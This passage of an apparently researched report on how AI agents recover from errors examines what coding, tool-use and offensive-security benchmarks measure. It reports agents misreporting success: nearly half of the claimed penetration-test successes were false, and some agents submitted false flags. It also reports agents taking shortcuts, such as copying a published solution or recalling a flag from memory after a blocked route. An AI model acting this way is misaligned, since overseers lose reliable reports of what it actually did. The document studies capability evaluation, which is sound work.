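Most of these experiments used short programs and older or smaller models. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer coding agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks, with and without the ability to run the project's code. Across Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, letting the agents run code raised the success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The agents made a single edit in 54 to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run the code.

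Contamination could explain part of this, so the researchers repeated the test with an older open model. They found no difference, but the comparison is weak because that model solved only 10% of the tasks either way. If the result holds, it limits what we can learn about recovery from SWE-bench. A score that barely changes when agents lose their main source of feedback cannot be a sensitive measure of how well they use that feedback.

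The agents' own checks were also unreliable. Among the two commercial agents' failures, 81 to 100% had passed the checks the agent chose to run, so the agent had no reason to revise them.

Newer models also struggle to notice errors. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) asked models, including one from the GPT-6 family, to change three-dimensional objects by editing the programs that draw them. Seeing a picture of the result helped up to 7.1 points more than rereading the code. Yet strong models that checked their own pictures revised their work at most 0.6 times on average, compared with at least 2.7 times when a reviewer commented on it. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that models judge their own work poorly. It does not show that self-review still lowers accuracy, as it did in 2023. That earlier result may not hold for current models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer.

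### Sparse feedback, wrong feedback and no clean restart

Feedback is sparse when it shows only that an agent has failed. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) measure in bits how little information this provides, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying the right edit among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, and ruling out one of them after a failed attempt provides about 0.0014 bits. A model that succeeds under these conditions must rely mostly on information it already had.

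LiveCodeBench's hidden tests give this kind of uninformative feedback, and the five revisions in the loop with variable values together solved 11 cases there, the same number as the single first attempt before them. A rejected flag in a CTF challenge is just as uninformative, although the agent can usually learn more by running other commands. The gains from detailed test results therefore depend partly on the test and do not carry over to a target that returns less information.

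Wrong feedback can be worse than no feedback. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had models write their own tests and then revise programs that failed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially solved 89.0% of HumanEval under a strict set of tests. Two rounds of revision with correct tests raised its score to 94.5%, but two rounds with its own tests lowered it to 79.3%. About 89% of the expected answers in its tests were right, but only 57% of its test suites had no wrong ones. The score fell less, to 86.6%, when the model was told only that a test had failed and did not see the expected answer.

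False alarms do the most damage when most programs are correct. If 90 out of 100 programs are correct and tests wrongly reject 40% of those, 36 correct programs fail, along with at most 10 faulty ones. On harder problems, more programs are wrong, so a failed test more often indicates a real error. Accordingly, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% on LiveCodeBench when it was told only whether its programs had passed its own tests. An agent attacking a network also has to devise many of its own checks, so the ability to doubt a result would matter there too, but benchmarks with reliable tests do little to measure that ability.

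Extra attempts are the cause of success least likely to carry over to offensive cyber operations. The pass@k formula assumes that every attempt starts from the same state and that a reliable check recognises a success. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on successive rounds of changes in a single workspace, so earlier mistakes remain and the first assumption fails. Pass rates fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. A second score, which separates the difficulty of each round from the accumulated state, stayed between 52 and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so much of the decline came from the state the agents had left behind. These were programming tasks, and what an intruder leaves behind in a network is different, but the result shows that success from a clean start can overstate success later in the same run.

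Working for longer does not make up for failing to diagnose the error either. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that neither the number of turns nor the amount of thinking tracked how much models improved faulty robot programs. Models that repaired little had made only small changes to their programs.

Diagnosis is the skill that most plausibly carries over, because it is an ability of the model rather than a feature of the test. But none of these experiments measured it in an offensive operation, and overall coding scores may predict it poorly. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several rounds of feedback, argues that writing a program and repairing it are largely separate abilities. Kimi K2.6 passed only 44.3% of tasks in the first round but fixed 66.0% of its failures in the second, a higher share than several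 models that did better in the first round. Such comparisons are imperfect because a model that fails fewer tasks is left with harder ones to fix.

This matters less when comparing two of the models in Arimbur's results, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved almost the same number of HumanEval problems at the first attempt (144 and 142). Given error messages, Qwen3 repaired 8 of its 20 failures and Gemini repaired 16 of its 22.

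## Recovery measured directly: computer-use and tool-use agents

Self-debugging experiments test recovery only on programs that the model can rewrite and run again. Other studies count recoveries among agents that operate desktop applications, use websites or call tools, which are functions that the harness runs at the model's request, such as one that looks up an order. None of these agents was attacking anything, but the studies measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from a final score. Several also keep the model the same while changing the error, or the reverse, which can help show whether a recovery rate depends on the model or on the test conditions.

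Recovery also depends on the cause of the error. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes internal errors, which are the agent's own mistakes, from external errors, which have a cause outside its control. An agent that passes the wrong date to a booking function has made an internal error, which it can usually fix by passing the right one. If the booking service is down, the error is external, and the agent has to wait, find another service or give up. Nearly all the errors in self-debugging experiments are internal, whereas a long cyber operation would probably contain both kinds.

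### Counting recoveries in recorded runs

Duan and colleagues used published recordings. In 986, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 carried out desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and in the other 273, GPT-5 used websites. Two language models independently marked where each error began, where the agent showed it had noticed, and where it recovered. They also described the observable state that would prove the recovery. Three researchers checked every annotation and, when the two models disagreed, reviewed the whole trace together. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

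By this count, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The web runs used a different model in a different harness, and their recordings had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence to confirm a recovery. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that errors on websites are harder to recover from.

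Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78. Agents typically noticed an error about one step after making it. In 73.3% of the desktop recoveries where the agent visibly recognized its error, it recovered within two more steps. That figure excludes errors that an agent noticed but never fixed, so it measures how fast successful recoveries were, not how likely an agent was to recover after noticing an error.

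Of the three desktop models, Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. The order was the same on the tasks where all three made errors (64.4%, 52.7% and 43.8%), so it was not just a result of which tasks went wrong. But Sonnet 4.5 left more unrecovered errors per run than Kimi (0.35 versus 0.31) because it made more errors in total, with 343 in 339 runs compared with Kimi's 271 in 343.

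The models also recovered on different tasks. Duan and colleagues found that, among the shared tasks where at least one model recovered from all its errors, only one model did so in 52.9% and all three did in 7.8%. Each model attempted each task once, so some of this variation is luck.

Recovering from one type of error did not predict better recovery from other types. After an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but from only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The average recovery rate over all errors was 51.7%. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned the first time, but some types of error may simply be easy enough that an agent keeps recovering from them without learning anything.

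### The same error for every model

In those recordings, each agent faced only its own errors, so a model could get a high recovery rate by making milder mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) avoids this by saving the state of a run just after an error and having different models continue from there. Its 129 saved states come from ordinary attempts at customer-service and other tool-use tasks. In one, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets a message confirming success, so a model that takes over has to work out from the conversation that something is wrong.

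Recovery was much rarer here. The best of 12 models, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors unaided and 43% when the prompt included a repair plan. The average over all 12 was 2% unaided and 11% with a plan. Telling the models that an earlier action was wrong made almost no difference for most of them, and neither did identifying the exact action. Dokme and colleagues also counted complete recoveries, in which the agent corrected the error, finished the task and, if there was a user, told the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol did this in 16% of runs unaided and 27% with a plan.

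These rates are probably lower because the two studies counted different kinds of errors. Weaker models can't be the reason, since GPT-6.1-sol is newer than any of the models in Duan and colleagues' recordings. The recordings included slips that an agent corrected a step later, whereas Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had changed something and still needed repair. Of these 129 errors, 15 had no possible fix, and the researchers could not establish one for another 57. On the customer-service and function-calling errors with a known fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan.

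The final score was a poor guide to recovery. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, in one case a duplicate payment. The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. On one set of function-calling tasks, with a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more of the errors than Gemma-4-31B (43% versus 30%) but completed fewer of the recoveries (19% versus 24%).

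*AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, shows how much recovery depends on the error itself. Agents continue from one another's failed runs. Mobile-Agent-v3-32B recovered from its own errors in 30.0% of cases, from Gemini Flash 3.0's in 82.4% and from a small Qwen model's in 10.0%. The recovering agent was the same throughout, so the differences come from the situations it inherited. The type of error partly explains this. An agent with a sound plan can redo a single failed step, which is a local correction, but an agent that has taken the wrong route must recognise this before it can change its plan.

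### Failures that the agent did not cause

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents change plans after an external error. They built 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them, giving every question at least two separate solutions. For example, one function might return the answer directly, while two others reach it when called in sequence. The agent's first solution failed with a message that the function was unavailable and that the agent should try a different one, but another solution still worked.

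Accuracy fell for all five models, with relative losses of 36.5% to 44.9%. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 71.4% to 41.1% and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. Because the test forces an error into every run, e is 1 in the earlier formula for success, and the accuracy after the failure is the recovery rate by run. This is a harsh measure of recovery because it also counts questions that the agent would have got wrong without the forced error.

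Accuracy without failures predicted the models' ranking with failures fairly well. Gemini ranked first and Llama 3.1 last in both conditions, and the rank correlation was 0.7, though five models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Accuracy without failures did not predict how much accuracy a model lost when failures occurred. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 64% without failures, but 35.3% and 38.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

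The agents could easily tell that something had failed, because the message was explicit, but they struggled to find the alternative. In 53 to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers listed just the three relevant functions in the prompt, Qwen2.5 lost little accuracy. The recovery rate therefore depended heavily on how many other functions surrounded the one the agent needed. When the researchers left only useless functions, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen2.5 generally kept trying.

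These are old models, but newer ones have similar difficulties. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks in which one or more tools failed. A failure was either explicit, such as an error code, or silent, such as a negative number of items in stock. It was also either temporary, so that a retry would work, or permanent. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, the models recovered on average from 81% of explicit temporary failures and 38% of explicit permanent ones. For silent failures, the reported gaps imply rates of about 28% and 18%. (Where no other route existed, Zhu and colleagues counted stopping as a recovery, which is more generous than reaching the goal.)

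Silent failures are harmful because agents build on the false result. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with large collections of tools, found that agents passed the returned value to another tool in 42.2% of cases after a silent failure and never after an explicit one.

General ability helped less with recovery than with ordinary tasks. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without failures but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from several developers are thin evidence for a trend, but Wang and colleagues also found that larger models answered more questions without becoming more resilient to failures. If this pattern holds, gains on ordinary benchmarks will tend to overstate gains in recovery.

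### The same failure, delivered differently

The only information a model gets about a failure is the text that the harness shows it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how much it matters how the failure is presented, using 13 open models and three kinds of failure, each with a different correct response. After a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. After an error that names a faulty value, it should correct the value and call again. If it lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

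The error normally appears as the result of the failed call. In one alternative, the researchers removed that call from the conversation and restated the error as a note in the user's message, without advice on what to do. Each cell below gives the share of correct responses when the error appeared as the call's result, then when it appeared as a note.

| Model | Repeated after a temporary failure | Corrected a faulty call | Stopped without permission |
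|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% → 100% | 48% → 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 100% | 2% → 95% | 100% → 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 98% → 92% | 2% → 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% → 100% | 38% → 87% | 100% → 100% |

With the usual delivery, Qwen3-8B stopped after nearly every failure, and Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again after nearly every failure. Llama was therefore right on most curable failures and wrong on most others, while Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. Neither distinguished the two kinds of failure, so which model seems better at recovery depends on the mix in the test. If 80% of the failures are curable, Llama responds correctly about 79% of the time (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 2%) and Qwen3-8B about 21%. If only 20% are curable, Llama drops to 21% and Qwen3-8B rises to 80%.

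The note made the two smaller Qwen models much more likely to call again, including when they should have stopped. Only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest of the four, improved without getting worse in any respect. These were artificial scenarios, and the note changed both the position of the error and the record of the failed call. A later experiment suggests that such details matter in larger models too. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permission failures when the error was delivered in the usual way. With the failed call removed and a note added to the user's original message, it stopped after 2%, although the note said that retrying would not help. With the call kept and the same note in a new message, it stopped every time.

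The effect varied across other tests. In a subset of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, delivering errors in a new message raised success on explicit failures by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet. Woo and colleagues point out that Loud/Quiet scores the final state of a long task, and improving one step may not change that state.

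Harnesses also differ in whether they report failures. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared runs of the same model on the same task in different harnesses. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness returned the failure as usable feedback, not on whether the model could repair the error. In one pair of runs, a command that opened an image editor hung. One harness stopped the command after a time limit and reported the timeout to the model, which then finished the task. The other had no time limit, so the model received no feedback.

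An agent may also be able to recover but not attempt it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of recovery, which requires the agent to return the computer to an earlier, intact state. Agents that carried on with their task rarely did this, but success rose more than tenfold when a model worked specifically on restoring a given state. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar, smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when the tools worked and 49.0% when they failed explicitly but temporarily. With a prompt that warned of failures and outlined responses, it completed 75.5% of tasks despite those failures.

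### Agreement without success

Some evaluators save a failed run and try several responses from that point, such as retrying or handing over to another agent. They repeat the trial to check whether the same response comes out best each time. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when nearly every attempt fails.

Suppose response A succeeds 90% of the time and response B 80%, and compare them with a pair that succeeds 20% and 10% of the time. If the evaluator tries each response once, the possible results are:

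| Result | A 90%, B 80% | A 20%, B 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Only B succeeds | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Both succeed | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

In both columns, A wins 18% of the time, B wins 8%, and they tie 74% of the time. Nearly all the ties are double successes in one column and double failures in the other, but you can't tell them apart from a record of winners alone. More trials don't help, because for both pairs, A's lead over B grows by one with probability 0.18 in each round, shrinks by one with probability 0.08, and otherwise stays the same. After any number of rounds, A is therefore equally likely to be ahead in either pair. For either pair, two independent one-round trials give the same result, counting ties, with probability 0.18² + 0.08² + 0.74²,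 or about 59%.

Xu and colleagues found the same thing in practice. For each of 12 failed runs from Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, they had three GPT-5.6 models try each of three responses eight times, for 864 attempts in total. For one of the models, Luna, independent trials agreed on the best response 85.4% of the time, but the chosen response succeeded 1.4% of the time. Whenever the trials agreed, all the responses had failed. The low success rate doesn't cleanly measure recovery either, because in 487 of the 864 attempts the model broke the test's format rules and the attempt was never graded.

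As with two responses, a pair of models that recover from 90% and 80% of errors produces the same pattern of wins as a pair that recover from 20% and 10%. An evaluator judging danger therefore needs the recovery rates, not just a ranking.

### How much belongs to the model

Some of the difference in recovery comes from the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 20.6 points on the same tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol was well ahead of the other models when they all inherited the same errors. But changes to the setting moved a single model's results by as much or more. One phone agent scored 10.0% or 82.4% depending on the source of the error, and adding a warning to the prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 26.5 points. The researchers chose these settings to bring out contrasts, and the largest effects of delivery came from small models, so the balance between model and setting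 may be different for the strongest current models. On customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol was the only model Dokme and colleagues tested that could use a bare notice of an error.

A score on a single benchmark describes a model under that benchmark's feedback, harness and mix of errors. Repair tasks mostly favour recovery, because the agent can undo its edits and a failed test is an explicit signal. All nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested recovered more often from explicit failures than from silent ones, so a model that handles failed tests well may do much worse when a target returns a plausible but false result.

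A low score is not conclusive either. An evaluator who had seen only Sonnet 4.6's 49.0% would have underestimated what the model could do with a different prompt. Underestimating is the more serious mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because whoever misuses the model can choose the prompt and the harness.

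## What a captured flag records: Cybench and other CTF suites

CTF challenges are the offensive tests most like repair tasks, so if repair scores predict performance on any offensive test, they should predict CTF scores. That would be evidence about error recovery only if CTF scores reflect how well agents recover from errors.

### How Cybench works

Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

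An agent scores 1 on a task if it produces the flag and 0 otherwise. In the original set-up, it had a single attempt of at most 15 actions and could see only its last three responses and their results. Its first answer ended the run, so it could not correct a wrong flag. These limits left little room for recovery. The eight models in that first test, all from 2024, solved between 5.0% and 17.5% of the tasks. None solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

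Zhang and colleagues also split each task into a series of questions leading to the flag, so that an agent could earn partial credit. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly on average, although it solved only 10.0% of the tasks without them. These step-by-step results are less useful for studying recovery because the questions can correct an agent's mistakes for it. In one run, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a flaw. The next question named the file, and GPT-4o then captured the flag without finding its own mistake.

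### From 10% to 100%

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports Cybench scores of 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and the steepest rise came in the second half of 2025. The scores were not all produced the same way, because many come from developers who tested only some of the tasks, and some older scores were corrected downward for contamination.

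Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Irregular keeps a set of private challenges that models are unlikely to have seen in training. On the hard ones, the best models at the time scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The harnesses also improved over the same period, so the gain isn't entirely due to better models.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 100% on Cybench in February 2026, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of that model's system card. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks the company could run, on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models. It also corrected some earlier scores after finding that its grader had rejected successful submissions, so even a simple flag check can be wrong.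 OpenAI has since retired its own CTF suite because it was saturated, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A saturated benchmark can't distinguish between models, even if their scores differ on other benchmarks. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score about 100% on Cybench. But on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, Anthropic reports 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview.

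Saturation also hides differences in recovery. A score of 100% means that the agent either made no errors or recovered in every run where it made one. Only the second case shows that the agent can recover, and only from the errors it made on these 35 tasks.

### How agents got their flags

A correct flag proves that the agent had the string, but not that it got it through an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced where each flag came from. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted 240 challenges from Cybench and three other benchmarks. Each attempt was limited to $3 of model calls.

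Two other model instances, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as judges. Each labelled the steps in every trace and looked for the first step that genuinely exploited the target. Security researchers then re-judged a sample of 92 traces without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had produced the flag and 86.7% of the verdicts that the trace showed no attack. They also reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. By the Claude judge's labels and these reviews, the 1,056 captured flags break down as follows:

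| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as a human reviewer confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read it from the target without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it or looked it up elsewhere | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed it, found it leaked in the run's context, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call the last three rows unsupported. These rows make up 16.2% of flags across the four benchmarks, but 31.0% of Cybench flags and 8.6% of CTFTiny flags. Reading an exposed flag isn't necessarily cheating. On some easy challenges, even a human reviewer couldn't always tell a shortcut from the intended solution.

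When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6%. The ranking of the models also changed, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.60. With only six models, a few swaps can lower the correlation a lot. The stricter score also excludes the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning, which is a valid way to solve a cipher. The 0.60 correlation may therefore overstate how much shortcuts affect the ranking.

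Two of the unsupported flags show why a recovery rate based on flags alone would mislead. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, so it went to the competition organisers' public code repository and found a written solution containing the flag. In a run on another benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge well known, and produced the flag anyway. A count of flags would include both runs as recoveries, because each agent met an external error and still reached the goal, but neither method would work against a target whose secrets nobody has published.

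Milner and colleagues also measured how steadily each run moved through the phases of an attack, from gathering information to exploiting a weakness. In solves that involved an attack, 80% of the moves between phases went forward, compared with 50% in the unsupported ones, so agents that carried out real attacks still backtracked sometimes. The amount of backtracking was associated about three times as strongly with the type of challenge and the benchmark as with the model.

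Backtracking is only a rough sign of recovery. An agent may return to an earlier phase because it learned something new rather than because it made a mistake, and it can correct a faulty command without changing phase. Simpler measures were even worse at showing how a run had gone. A keyword test on the command that first revealed the flag marked 28.2% of the flags that followed an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious. Milner and colleagues had to reconstruct the whole sequence of actions and results to distinguish the two groups.

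### Budgets, repeated runs and refusals

The limits that testers set also affect the score. *Beyond Success Rate* gave agents up to $2.10 per run on 39 Cybench tasks and averaged three runs per task. The agents did not know their budget, so cutting off the finished traces at $0.80 shows roughly what a lower limit would have produced. Between the $0.80 cutoff and the full $2.10 budget, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 55.6% to 74.4%, DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 76.1% to 86.3%, and GPT-5.5's from 91.5% to 94.0%.

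About a quarter of Opus 4.8's successes thus cost more than $0.80, compared with about 3% of GPT-5.5's. *Beyond Success Rate* suggests that extra money buys longer exploration and "more chances to recover from false starts". That is plausible, but the study measured spending and tool calls, not errors. A long task can also be expensive even if the agent makes no mistakes.

Similar scores can come from very different runs. In another test with the $2.10 limit, Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of the tasks and averaged 24 tool calls per run. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% under the $0.80 limit and averaged 96 calls. Flash may have made many more errors and recovered from them, or it may work in smaller steps.

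Counting only the best of several runs rewards starting over. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench when Zhang and colleagues gave it one attempt and 17.5% when they counted the best of three. Averaging the runs avoids this problem, and the UK AI Security Institute averages five or ten runs per model on its own CTF suite. The number of answers allowed within a run also matters, because an agent whose first flag is wrong can still recover under the three-answer rule in *Beyond Success Rate*, whereas the original Cybench rule would have ended its run.

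A low score may also reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 9.4% in *Beyond Success Rate* because it refused to continue in 106 of 117 runs. It solved the task in the other 11. After the testers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol scored 87.2%, although other conditions may have changed between the two tests. Claude Fable 5 refused in every run and scored zero.

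The harness and the test environment can matter more than the budget. In Milner and colleagues' test, which had a $3 limit, the median model captured the flag in 36% of Cybench runs. Five of their six models also appear in *Beyond Success Rate*, where, with a much smaller budget, four scored above 70% and the fifth scored 43.9%. The two studies used different harnesses, and in at least one of Milner and colleagues' runs the target was unreachable. An evaluator who used the 36% to measure how well these models recover would badly underestimate them.

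### The same test with newer vulnerabilities

In ExploitBench, agents try to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 100.0% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned about contamination and built a second version from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. For this version, which covers June to August 2026, the announcement lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol.

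OpenAI's documents therefore confirm the gap between 100% and 39%, but contamination may not explain all of it. The older test pools five attempts at each vulnerability and gives partial credit for progress, so one complete success in five earns full marks. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of complete success. That figure must be an average over repeated attempts, because 39% of 20 vulnerabilities is 7.8, not a whole number.

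If Astra had an independent 39% chance of success on each attempt at every vulnerability, its chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%, and most of the gap would come from the scoring. If Astra instead always succeeded on some vulnerabilities and never on the others, pooling five attempts would make no difference. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth. OpenAI also notes that some of the newer vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. Sol's score partly reflects a 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% in a test where it hit fewer limits.

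One run in the system card does show Astra relying on memory. Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given on the older test, then recalled a different one, exploited it, and received full credit. This was a real change of plan after a failure, and a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. But because the alternative came from memory, the run is weak evidence of what Astra would do without a known flaw to fall back on.

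ExploitGym, a similar benchmark with 869 challenges, would have rejected this run because it requires a judge model to confirm that the agent used the intended vulnerability. This rule makes ExploitGym a cleaner test of whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw. But an agent that recovers by giving up on the intended flaw and finding another way in gets no credit.

### Whether hard challenges require recovery

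In one respect, a flag is a better check than a test suite, because an agent is very unlikely to produce a long hidden string by accident. Milner and colleagues found only one lucky guess among 1,056 flags. But like a passing patch, a flag does not show whether the run contained any errors.

A defender of CTF scores could reply that solving a hard challenge always takes trial and error. Some Cybench tasks took the first human team most of a day, and an agent seems unlikely to solve them without a single failed idea. The budget results partly support this reply. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after more than 800 tool calls, and an agent that succeeds that late has probably abandoned several approaches.

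This makes a high score on hard, unfamiliar challenges reasonable evidence that a model can recover from some errors. But the evidence weakens as models improve, because stronger models need fewer attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the Cybench tasks with an average of 21 tool calls per run. Some of those calls were surely mistakes, but many runs may have contained no serious error. Success on tasks that once required recovery may now mainly show that the model gets things right the first time.

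Most CTF challenges also make trial and error easier, because a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged and the agent knows that a solution exists. With Cybench scores already at 82%, Irregular found that models often produced correct commands but, in larger and less predictable environments, struggled to work out what to try next when one path was blocked.

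## What offensive agents do after an error: audits of penetration-testing runs

In a penetration test, someone attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. When an agent does this, its trace shows how it responded to each failure, which a captured flag does not. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) read 360 of these traces by hand for *From Assistant to Agent*. Their 20 tasks used simulated targets, each with a publicly known vulnerability from between 2014 and 2023. The researchers told the agent which vulnerability to use and what to obtain, such as the contents of a certain file, but gave it no source code. The tasks therefore tested whether an agent could apply published knowledge to a particular machine, not whether it could find an unknown flaw.

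They tested three systems. PentestGPT proposes commands, and a human operator carries them out unchanged. PentestAgent runs its own commands. EnIGMA does too, but its developers designed it for CTF challenges. Each system attempted every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with the newer GPT-5.1. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the audit is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often current ones do.

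### Claimed and actual successes

The systems claimed success in 132 of the 360 runs. The auditors accepted 69 runs as successes, so at least 63 of the claims (48%) were false. In some of these runs, the agent mistook an unusual response from the target for proof that its attack had worked, and in others it had guessed the answer.

The auditors also rejected results that an agent obtained by exploiting a different weakness from the one named in the task. This rule, like ExploitGym's, gives an agent no credit for recovering by changing its plan.

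A false success matters for recovery because an agent that judges its task complete stops looking for errors. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, found the same problem in CTF-style web challenges. They ran 13 open-source systems on 22 challenges, and more than 15 people spent four months reading the logs from these and related tests. Their table of false flags lists 28 cases from six of the systems, although the paper's introduction gives the number of systems as eight. Some false flags remained when the researchers switched to stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

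In one of these runs, the agent completed the difficult part of the attack, then mistook a piece of its own test text for the flag and stopped. Sometimes the harness was at fault. One harness automatically submitted a placeholder because the model had written it in the format of a flag. A CTF grader rejects a false flag, so the score stays correct, but on a real network the agent would get no signal that it was wrong.

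### How far the failed runs got

A failed run may have stopped at the first step or just short of the goal. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues divided each task into milestones and calculated

effective progress = milestones reached / milestones in the task

A successful run scores 1, and a run that reaches three of six milestones scores 0.5, however many actions it takes. Agents can reach a milestone by any valid method, but they get no credit for repeated or irrelevant actions.

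The table shows the results for each combination of system and model, and the last column is calculated from the others. For example, PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 averaged 0.565 over 60 runs, a total of 33.9. Its 15 successful runs account for 15 of that, which leaves 18.9 for the 45 failed runs, an average of 0.42 each.

| System and model | Runs solved | Tasks solved at least once in three runs | Average progress, all runs | Average progress, failed runs |
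|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4.1 | 6.7% | 15% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PentestGPT, GPT-5.1 | 25.0% | 35% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-4.1 | 10.0% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.1 | 31.7% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 45% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| EnIGMA, GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 45% | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The stronger model, GPT-5.1, helped two of the three systems. PentestAgent solved three times as many runs with it as with GPT-4.1, and PentestGPT solved nearly four times as many. EnIGMA solved 13 of its 60 runs with GPT-4.1 and 12 with GPT-5.1, a difference too small to count as a decline. EnIGMA's lack of improvement suggests that an attack's outcome depends on more than the model's ability.

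PentestAgent's failed runs got about equally far with both models, so the newer one, GPT-5.1, raised the average mainly by completing more runs. But GPT-5.1 probably solved the easier tasks, leaving harder ones among its failures, so the similar scores may understate its improvement.

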